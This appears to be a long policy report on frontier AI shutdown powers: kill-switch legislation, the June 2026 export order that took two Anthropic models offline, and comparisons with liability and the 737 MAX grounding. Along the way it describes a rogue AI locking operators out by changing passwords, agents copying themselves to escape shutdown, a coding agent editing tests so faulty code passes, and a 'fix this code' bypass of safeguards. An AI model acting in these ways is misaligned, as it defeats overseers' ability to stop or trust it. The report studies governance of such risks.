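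Backup power may defeat an order even when officials have the right address. The study cites two recent events in which data centres kept running on their own power after losing their grid connection. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Northern Virginia, which has a very large concentration of data centres. The data centres that the substation served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes another event near Washington, in which data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds. The sudden loss of demand made lights flicker as far away as Chicago, so a hasty disconnection could also disturb the grid for everyone else.

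Some new data centers will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one firm is tracking 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Cutting power to such a site requires stopping its generators, which takes the operator's cooperation or officials on the premises.

The law is just as inadequate. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

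Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves on other computers. This leaves a fairly narrow range of cases, in which the agent is dangerous enough to justify closing a data centre but not skilled enough to leave it. The range will probably shrink as agents improve. They also exclude threats to civilisation, because officials facing one might disregard the legal obstacles. Even so, they make a good case for an easier reform than rewriting electricity law. Congress could let the government order a data-centre operator to isolate particular machines, and to switch off its generators if that fails.

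A British proposal in May 2026 would have created a power of this kind by allowing the government to shut data centres, but the government rejected a kill switch in September. A power to shut data centres works even when the developer has lost control or is in another country. However, the proposed power would have covered only data centres in Britain, and the leading developers are American and can serve British customers from abroad.

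### A new target for attackers

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises the most alarming objection, which is that someone who gained control of a switch that stops a widely used model could disable thousands of businesses at once. An attacker might not need the switch, because it could be enough to forge a government order or manipulate a few agents so that a model that was working properly looked as if it had gone rogue.

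The objection that an intruder could abuse a kill switch applies mainly to a switch that the government could operate remotely. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would instead send an order to a company, whose staff would carry it out. Developers of hosted models can already close accounts and withdraw a model, so an intruder with enough access to abuse a kill switch could probably do serious damage without one. A poorly designed switch would still add to the danger, so companies should require two people to approve a full shutdown and confirm every order through a separate channel. They should also be able to restore the service quickly after a false order.

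The article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown switch that depends on those passwords would fail when the company most needed it, so the controls should run on separate equipment with credentials that no agent can read. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic switch could stop a run that hesitant staff would have allowed to continue, but attackers would have a strong incentive to learn what triggers it.

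### Political misuse and unclear triggers

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised the government or refused a contract. The Kill Switch Act is quite vulnerable to such abuse because its triggers are broad and its orders never expire. Read literally, the trigger phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer covers a coding agent that quietly edits a test so that its faulty program passes, which developers often see. The bill requires the government's response to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to decide what counts as proportionate.

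A broad definition suits a duty to report incidents, because an unnecessary report is a small burden. An order to stop a model that millions of people use should require a narrower definition, with evidence that serious harm has occurred or is a real prospect. Congress could lower section 8's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion for this purpose and still exclude the agent that cheats on a test.

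Section 8 offers better protection against abuse because it requires written findings, hearings and expiry dates. It would also bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might have affected the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June, although officials can often avoid such a rule by giving a different reason. If Congress passed both bills as written, section 8 would block some orders under the Kill Switch Act, unless that act expressly referred to section 8. Section 8 would not bind state officials, so California could still adopt the shutdown authority it has proposed.

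The weak point in section 8 is the 45 days without court review. A judge could hear the government's evidence in private within a week, while the order stayed in force. This would reduce safety only slightly and make it much harder to shut down a competitor or a critic on a pretext.

### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model may itself endanger people. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans, or a utility that uses one to predict demand, may have no one left who remembers the old procedure. Officials who know this may hesitate to order a shutdown even when they should.

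The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider a graduated system in which a company could slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move a service to a backup or an earlier version before shutting anything down. Returning to an earlier version seems the most practical of these for many customers, provided that it doesn't share the fault. But the Secretary doesn't have to adopt any of these measures, and the bill doesn't require hospitals or utilities to prepare for losing the model.

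Supporters argue in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* that federal action would not stop companies from innovating or developing useful products. They are probably right about the duty to maintain a kill switch, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. But a long shutdown could ruin a company that sells a single model.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

The best argument for requiring a kill switch is that an AI company that can stop its own models quickly is safer, even if the US government never orders a shutdown or lacks the authority to do so. Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, and their operators normally use them without waiting for an official order.

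The Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain" a shutdown capability but not to test it, and the government would inspect it only after an order. The first real test might therefore come during an emergency. If the capability failed because of a technical defect, the bill would not count the failure as a violation as long as the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed while an AI agent was attacking a hospital could repair the switch three weeks later and argue that it owed no penalty.

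Companies would also probably build their shutdown systems before seeing the government's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. The rules requiring companies to have a shutdown capability would be due 90 days after enactment, but the standards would not be due until day 180.

An annual drill would fix much of this. An outside examiner could pick a model and a time, start a harmless test agent inside the company's network without warning, and measure how long staff took to notice it, decide what to do and stop every copy. The company would then have to show that it could restore the service and that important customers had switched to their backups. It could redirect a small share of traffic for the drill and keep the public service open.

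Deciding whether to shut a system down would often be the hardest part, as it was when OpenAI's staff let the June test run continue. Drills would help staff make that decision, especially if the company told them beforehand that it wouldn't punish them for an unnecessary shutdown. Drills could also reveal credentials that nobody knew an agent held, which the company could then revoke before an emergency.

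## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government has made a developer take frontier models offline once, without a shutdown law to rely on. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

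### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release widely.

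Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of them. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), Fable 5 refused to search a piece of code for security flaws but agreed to repair it, which meant finding the flaws first. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to the conversation with Bessent.

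Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for help, and the NSA replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be stripped away. Officials then pressed Anthropic by phone. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

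The letter is the best evidence of what the government required. Bloomberg published it on 16 June; officials had not. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That term covers most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

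Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. A company that already verified its users' citizenship could have kept its models available to them.

### Conflicting accounts of the warning

Most of what the public knows about Friday's phone calls comes from anonymous people on either side of the dispute. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat. An official described hours of talks earlier that day. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Reuters, said the whole effort took around 24 hours.

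A later lawsuit gave a third version, in which Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order itself, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That doesn't fit the known times well, because Anthropic took more than four hours to comply after the letter arrived, and nobody has reported a penalty. The 90 minutes more likely applied to the phone demand, which would put the deadline at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter.

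Officials also said they had trouble reaching Dario Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. So even accounts from Anthropic's side place the first contact about an hour before the ultimatum.

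David Sacks wrote on X the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amodei did argue that the problem was narrow, and officials may have taken that as a refusal.

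The more important disagreement is about how severe the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable, and administration officials believed it opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

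Anthropic ran that comparison itself, but outside experts broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the model had done only what defenders need. About 100 security professionals signed a letter making a similar point about rival models. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but the NSA has not published its findings and may have got further than Amazon did.

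### How each model came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
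| 26 June | Still restricted | Licence no longer needed for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Public access returns | Back for approved US organisations; wider access still under discussion |

Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, allowed Mythos 5 to be used by organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. After 30 June no organisation needed a licence, but Anthropic's other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 while the company coordinated with the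 government on restoring their access.

To bring Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming work. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The government had reportedly demanded perfect safeguards, but it accepted ones that people can sometimes bypass.

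Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own tester, tested both the old safeguards that had prompted the order and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

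Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation requires licences where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the public record supports some concern about those services, given the models' reported capabilities. But Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

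Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Whether chatting with a model counts as a release depends on what exactly the government is controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possibilities:

- The weights are the clearest case, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
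- Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as hacking software.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit under the law, and it is what Anthropic had to cut off.

The department's past positions make the third theory hard to defend. It issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguishes potential access to technology from its release. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from them.

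In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", but that was the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, later told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to right about ordinary users, although the government has a much better claim to authority over the weights.

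No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded Lutnick's authority under the 2018 act or any other law. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise very consequential powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

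Earlier in 2026, in a separate dispute, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that label unlawful and a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling makes it more reasonable to suspect retaliation in June, but it concerned another department and did not determine Lutnick's motives.

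There is also evidence against a purely personal motive. An official told Axios that other models were less dangerous than Mythos. HSF Kramer noted that later in June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, so Anthropic was not the only company it restrained.

### The order as an emergency measure

Officials had a serious case for acting quickly. Anthropic had spent months warning about what Mythos-class models could do, several companies had raised the alarm, and the NSA thought the safeguards could fail. Waiting for complete proof could have given criminals time to attack banks or hospitals, while a mistaken order could be reversed. Officials say they asked for a voluntary fix first and used export controls as a last resort.

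Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of the letter and about a day after Amazon's call to Bessent. That speed depended on Anthropic cooperating and not having published the models' weights.

The public evidence was much too weak to justify withdrawing the models. Nobody has publicly shown that the bypass let Fable 5 carry out a complete attack, the ability that made Mythos-class models alarming. Based on what is publicly known, the government could reasonably have demanded a patch within days, with closer monitoring in the meantime. Withdrawal would have been easier to defend if the NSA had found a more general bypass, but then the government should have given Anthropic the details that night so engineers could start fixing it.

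The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal could misuse the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and it barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. It also covered Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted partners. An earlier dispute may explain this, though nothing in the letter confirms it. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

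Nobody has published a reliable total for users' losses. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and Legion called its losses "existential". Legion's claim looks exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

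Defenders abroad lost more. Britain's AISI was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported a warning from the French politician Bruno Retailleau that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". The resulting loss of trust could last longer than the outage itself, which lasted 18 days.

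Anthropic had very little chance to contest the order. It received no written evidence or hearing beforehand, and afterwards it negotiated instead of suing. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company that sued would have to argue that an official had exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle before a court could rule, because it had a stock market listing pending and was valued at $965 billion.

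The letter set no expiry date or condition for ending the controls. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says they would last until Lutnick sent another letter. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the bypass. But when the controls ended, Anthropic also promised earlier government access to new models, along with staff and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued existing work, and some had little to do with the bypass. An official with an open-ended shutdown power can use it to obtain such promises, whether or not that was the purpose here.

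### What a compulsory review would have changed

The government had already been able to examine Fable 5. Anthropic says US officials helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before release, as part of thousands of hours of work by several teams. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Sources also told Fox Business that officials had described the release as the first test of the 2 June executive order. A law that guaranteed only early access would therefore have changed very little.

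Requiring officials to reach a written decision might have helped. Anthropic had said openly that people would find narrow bypasses, so an official approving the model would have had to decide which ones to tolerate. That decision would have made it harder for the government to treat a narrow bypass as an emergency three days after release. Under Rasser's plan, examiners could also have checked Anthropic's main defence over a weekend and required only a patch.

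This is conjecture, and the review could have reached the opposite result. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If the agency had been able to block releases, the public might not have got the model in June at all. That would have spared customers a sudden withdrawal, but perhaps made them wait longer. It is also unclear whether reviewers would have found this bypass, or worried about it if they had. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, Lutnick could have sent the same letter the day after another agency approved the model.

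Agreement on how to measure a bypass would probably have helped most. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score higher on ease of discovery, because it was simple and the press soon described it. Officials would dispute the first score, but testers could largely settle the matter by giving Fable 5 and its rivals the same tasks.

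## How the two approaches compare on the same dangers

The June order dealt with one kind of danger, a way around a released model's safeguards. The table below compares oversight and shutdown orders on that danger and four others. It assumes that examiners are competent and have good access, and that officials have clear legal authority to give an order.

| Danger | What oversight could find | What an order could still stop | Speed of an order | Main cost |
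|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ability that tests reveal | Most clear cases, before release | Further use of a hosted model | Hours, once officials know | Delayed launch under oversight; lost service under an order |
| A safeguard bypass found after release | Easy bypasses, but few of the obscure ones | Further use of the bypass | Hours to withdraw the model, days to repair it | Lost service for everyone if officials choose full withdrawal |
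| An escape during internal testing | Weak containment and missing monitors | Runs the company still controls | Days or weeks if nobody knows whose model it is | Small, because the model has no customers |
| Stolen or published weights | Poor security; dangerous abilities before publication | New downloads from cooperative websites | Too late for existing copies | Slower research; delayed or cancelled publication |
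| Harm that builds up unnoticed | Little before release, more through later studies | Future harm only | Months or years | Very high, because many people depend on the model by then |

Oversight has its clearest advantage over shutdown orders when a test can demonstrate the danger before release. If a model takes over a well-defended test network, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict access before any criminal tries the same thing. A shutdown order issued a month after release would stop further attacks through the developer's service, but the criminals would keep the passwords and data they had already taken.

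Bypasses of a model's safeguards are harder to find in advance because the public spends more time searching than any examiner can. Suppose ten experts each spend 100 hours attacking the safeguards. If the model then attracts 10 million users, and one in a thousand spends an hour trying to break it, the public will search for ten times as long as the experts. A government therefore needs some way to respond to later discoveries, though it will seldom need to withdraw the whole model, which is what happened with Fable 5.

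Stopping a model that escapes during internal testing causes little disruption, but detecting the escape in time is difficult, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Examiners could do more good by checking beforehand that every risky run has a monitor and someone willing to stop it than officials could by ordering a shutdown afterwards.

### Stolen and published weights

Both approaches work badly once a model's weights have left the developer's control, and the weights can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which can be downloaded in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If officials needed a day to have a website remove such a model, thousands of people might already have it.

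A developer can make theft much slower by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same model would take about nine days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing. An examiner can check for such a limit before training begins. After a theft, an order to shut down the developer's service would not affect the thief's copy. It might help the thief by taking the model away from security teams who were using it to find and repair flaws.

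Officials would still have a few options if a frontier model were stolen. For example, cloud companies could refuse to host it, since serving it to many users requires a lot of expensive chips. That would hinder a large criminal business more than a small group with its own machines.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, review before release is the last chance to control every copy. A regulator unsure about the model could require the developer to offer it as a hosted service for several months first. This would allow time to discover ways to bypass its safeguards, as well as unexpected abilities, while the developer could still withdraw it.

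Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they expect that on the current path developers will openly release highly capable models. They think this would drastically increase the risk from malicious users, for example by helping them make biological weapons. They also doubt that heavy investment in defensive technology would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Cyberattacks are somewhat easier to defend against, since one software update can fix a flaw for everyone who installs it.

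### Harm that builds up unnoticed

Suppose a chatbot's advice seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including one such case. With 100 million users, the chatbot would harm about 1,000 people, but each family would see only one case and probably blame something else. Nobody would ask for a shutdown order until someone noticed the pattern.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An AI regulator could require large developers to fund long-term studies of their users. By the time a study found harm, the model might be part of thousands of products, so replacing it gradually would usually be safer than shutting it down overnight.

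### When a review is worth its cost

A simple model can show how much these differences matter. All the figures in it are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a new AI model has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that a review finds the flaw if it exists. If the review misses it, the AI model does harm worth *h* a day for *t* days until a shutdown, which itself costs *s*. The review costs *c*, including delays from false alarms. It pays for itself when:

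*c* < *p* × *d* × (*h* × *t* + *s*)

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *d* is 0.5, *h* is $200 million, *t* is three days and *s* is $1 billion.

- Harm before the shutdown: $200 million × 3 = $600 million
- Total loss from a missed flaw: $600 million + $1 billion = $1.6 billion
- Value of the review: 0.1 × 0.5 × $1.6 billion = $80 million

The review is worth having if it costs less than $80 million. Avoiding the shutdown accounts for $50 million of its value, more than preventing the harm itself.

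Delay would probably make up most of the cost. Suppose the examiners' work costs $5 million, every launch slips by ten days, and one in ten sound models waits another 30 days because of a false alarm. Since 90% of models are sound, the average delay is 12.7 days, ignoring time spent repairing real flaws. The review then pays for itself only if a day's delay costs less than about $5.9 million. A popular model could earn more than that in a day, but its customers can keep using the previous version, so they miss only the new version's improvements.

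| Change to the example | Most the review can cost and still pay |
|---|---|
| No change | $80 million |
| The flaw also causes a $20 billion loss that nobody can reverse | $1.08 billion |
| The review finds only 10% of serious flaws | $16 million |
| The shutdown takes three hours | $51 million |
| The shutdown takes three hours and costs $100 million | $6 million |
| Examiners' preparation cuts the shutdown to one day for flaws they miss | $100 million |

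The comparison depends most on whether the harm can be reversed. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, shutting it down the same afternoon prevents very little of the harm, so even an expensive review with mediocre tests is worthwhile. When harm is reversible, a fast and cheap shutdown can replace much of the review, so a company whose customers have working backups has a fair claim to a lighter review for those dangers.

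A weak review can increase expected losses if it makes officials less watchful. Suppose a review finds only 10% of flaws, and a shutdown takes four days instead of three because officials are less watchful after a model passes. The expected loss is $160 million without the review and 0.1 × 0.9 × $1.8 billion, or $162 million, with it, so the public would be slightly worse off even if the review were free. But examiners can make a review more valuable by also testing the kill switch and preparing officials, as the last row of the table shows.

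The same figures give a rough rule for when to order a shutdown. Suppose the developer needs ten days to repair a flaw while the model keeps running. A shutdown would cost $1 billion whether or not the alarm was real, and would prevent $2 billion of harm if it was. Officials should then order one only if they think the alarm is more likely to be real than false. If the repair took two days, a shutdown would cost more than the harm it prevented, even if officials were certain the alarm was real.

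Nobody has measured *p* or *d* for frontier models, so the formula can't show whether a particular law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But it can still help readers see whether two people disagree about the danger, the tests or the harm from delay.

### What economists say about safety rules and liability

Economists have long studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that should determine which to use: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

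A company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But liability makes a company careful only if it expects to pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalises this. In the model, a company that could cause harm *h* behaves as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is the company's assets. If a company with $10 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm, and victims would sue half the time, it would take only as much care as if it could cause $5 billion of harm.

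Safety rules don't depend on the company's ability to pay. But the regulator in the model can't tell which companies are riskiest, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell found that using both rules and liability is usually best, because the standard sets a minimum and liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to do more. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing to the rules. It may be nearly that weak for the worst frontier AI disasters. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would cover a very large accident, but much of that value would disappear if the company caused one.

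Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave another reason to combine the two. A company can't be sure how much care a court will later demand. If it has only a rough idea, a little extra care hardly changes its chance of losing in court, so it tends to take too little. If it knows the standard fairly precisely, it may take more care than necessary to be safe. A safety rule can correct the shortfall, and it should be less strict than if there were no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of a new and highly uncertain technology, which frontier AI resembles.

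Money also can't fully compensate people for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that relying on negligence claims alone is inefficient in such cases, and that combining them with safety regulation may be best.

The economic argument against routine review is its cost. Shavell (2012) explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs, while regulators usually examine it whether or not there is harm. A regulator that reviews 25 models a year pays for 25 reviews even if only one model is dangerous. This is a good reason to review low-risk models lightly, but the money saved would be tiny compared with the cost of one irreversible disaster.

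The analogy between liability and shutdown orders is weak. Liability works largely by making companies careful in advance, because they expect to pay for harm. A shutdown order doesn't compensate victims, and its cost to the company depends on lost sales, not on the damage. A laboratory with no customers would lose almost nothing, however dangerous its model. But an order can stop ongoing harm, even if the company could never have paid for it. A mistaken order affects far more people than a mistaken court judgment against one company, because every customer loses the service.

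Liability justifies looser safety rules because it encourages risky companies to exceed them. Congress can't apply that finding to a shutdown power, which justifies a lighter review only where it can limit the damage.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a test of whether prior approval removes the need for emergency powers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that new flight-control software called MCAS had played a critical part in both crashes. A faulty reading from a single sensor could cause MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

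Boeing had evidence of the danger that the FAA apparently never saw. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result, and Boeing had no legal duty to share it. Boeing employees also did some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. One of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency.

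A stricter review might have caught the problem, so the case doesn't show that approval is useless. It does suggest that an AI law should require developers to hand over unfavourable internal test results, and that developers' staff should not act as the regulator's examiners.

The FAA could have grounded the plane after the first crash, but instead it issued instructions to pilots that did not mention MCAS. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

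That estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If we spread the predicted crashes evenly over the 4,800 planes and 30 years in the FAA's calculation, there was roughly a 2% chance that one of the fewer than 400 planes then in service would crash before July. Waiting may have looked tolerable at that level of risk. If one pilot in ten had responded wrongly, the chance would have been about 20%. Boeing's own simulator test was a reason to doubt the assumption of one in 100.

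China, the EU and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause, without establishing what the cause was. The order took effect at once, but planes already in the air could land, and operators could get permits to fly without passengers for repairs and testing. An AI shutdown order could make similar exceptions so that hospitals could finish urgent work and engineers could test a repair.

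In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks. The grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Meanwhile, Boeing found further problems, including a software fault unrelated to MCAS that could also move the plane's tail controls without a pilot's command. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required operators to make corrections, train pilots and carry out maintenance before flying passengers again.

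By January 2020, Boeing put the total cost of the crisis, including the long grounding, at $18.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997* (2020). FlightGlobal (2020) reported that this total included $8.3 billion in concessions to customers and $6.3 billion in extra production costs. Correcting the software before certification would surely have cost a small fraction of the total.

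The 737 MAX is strong evidence against relying on approval alone. It also suggests that an agency may be slow to stop a product it has approved, because doing so means admitting a mistake. A legislature could reduce that reluctance by giving the shutdown decision to officials who took no part in the approval. Those officials would still have a harder job than the FAA had, because harm from an AI system may be harder to detect than a plane crash, and the system might copy itself before it is shut down.

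### Four positions on what governments should do

The case for having neither compulsory review nor a shutdown power is that companies understand their models better than officials do, can repair a hosted model within hours, and have some reason to be careful because they can be sued. Having neither would also avoid delays and prevent politicians from using these powers against their critics. This argument is reasonable for small, reversible harms but weak for large ones, because a company may be unable to pay for the damage and victims may never discover which model harmed them. Barnett and Scher also think light regulation can't last, since governments will step in as AI becomes important to their economies and armed forces. The June order supports that prediction, because it came from an administration that had just disclaimed compulsory licensing.

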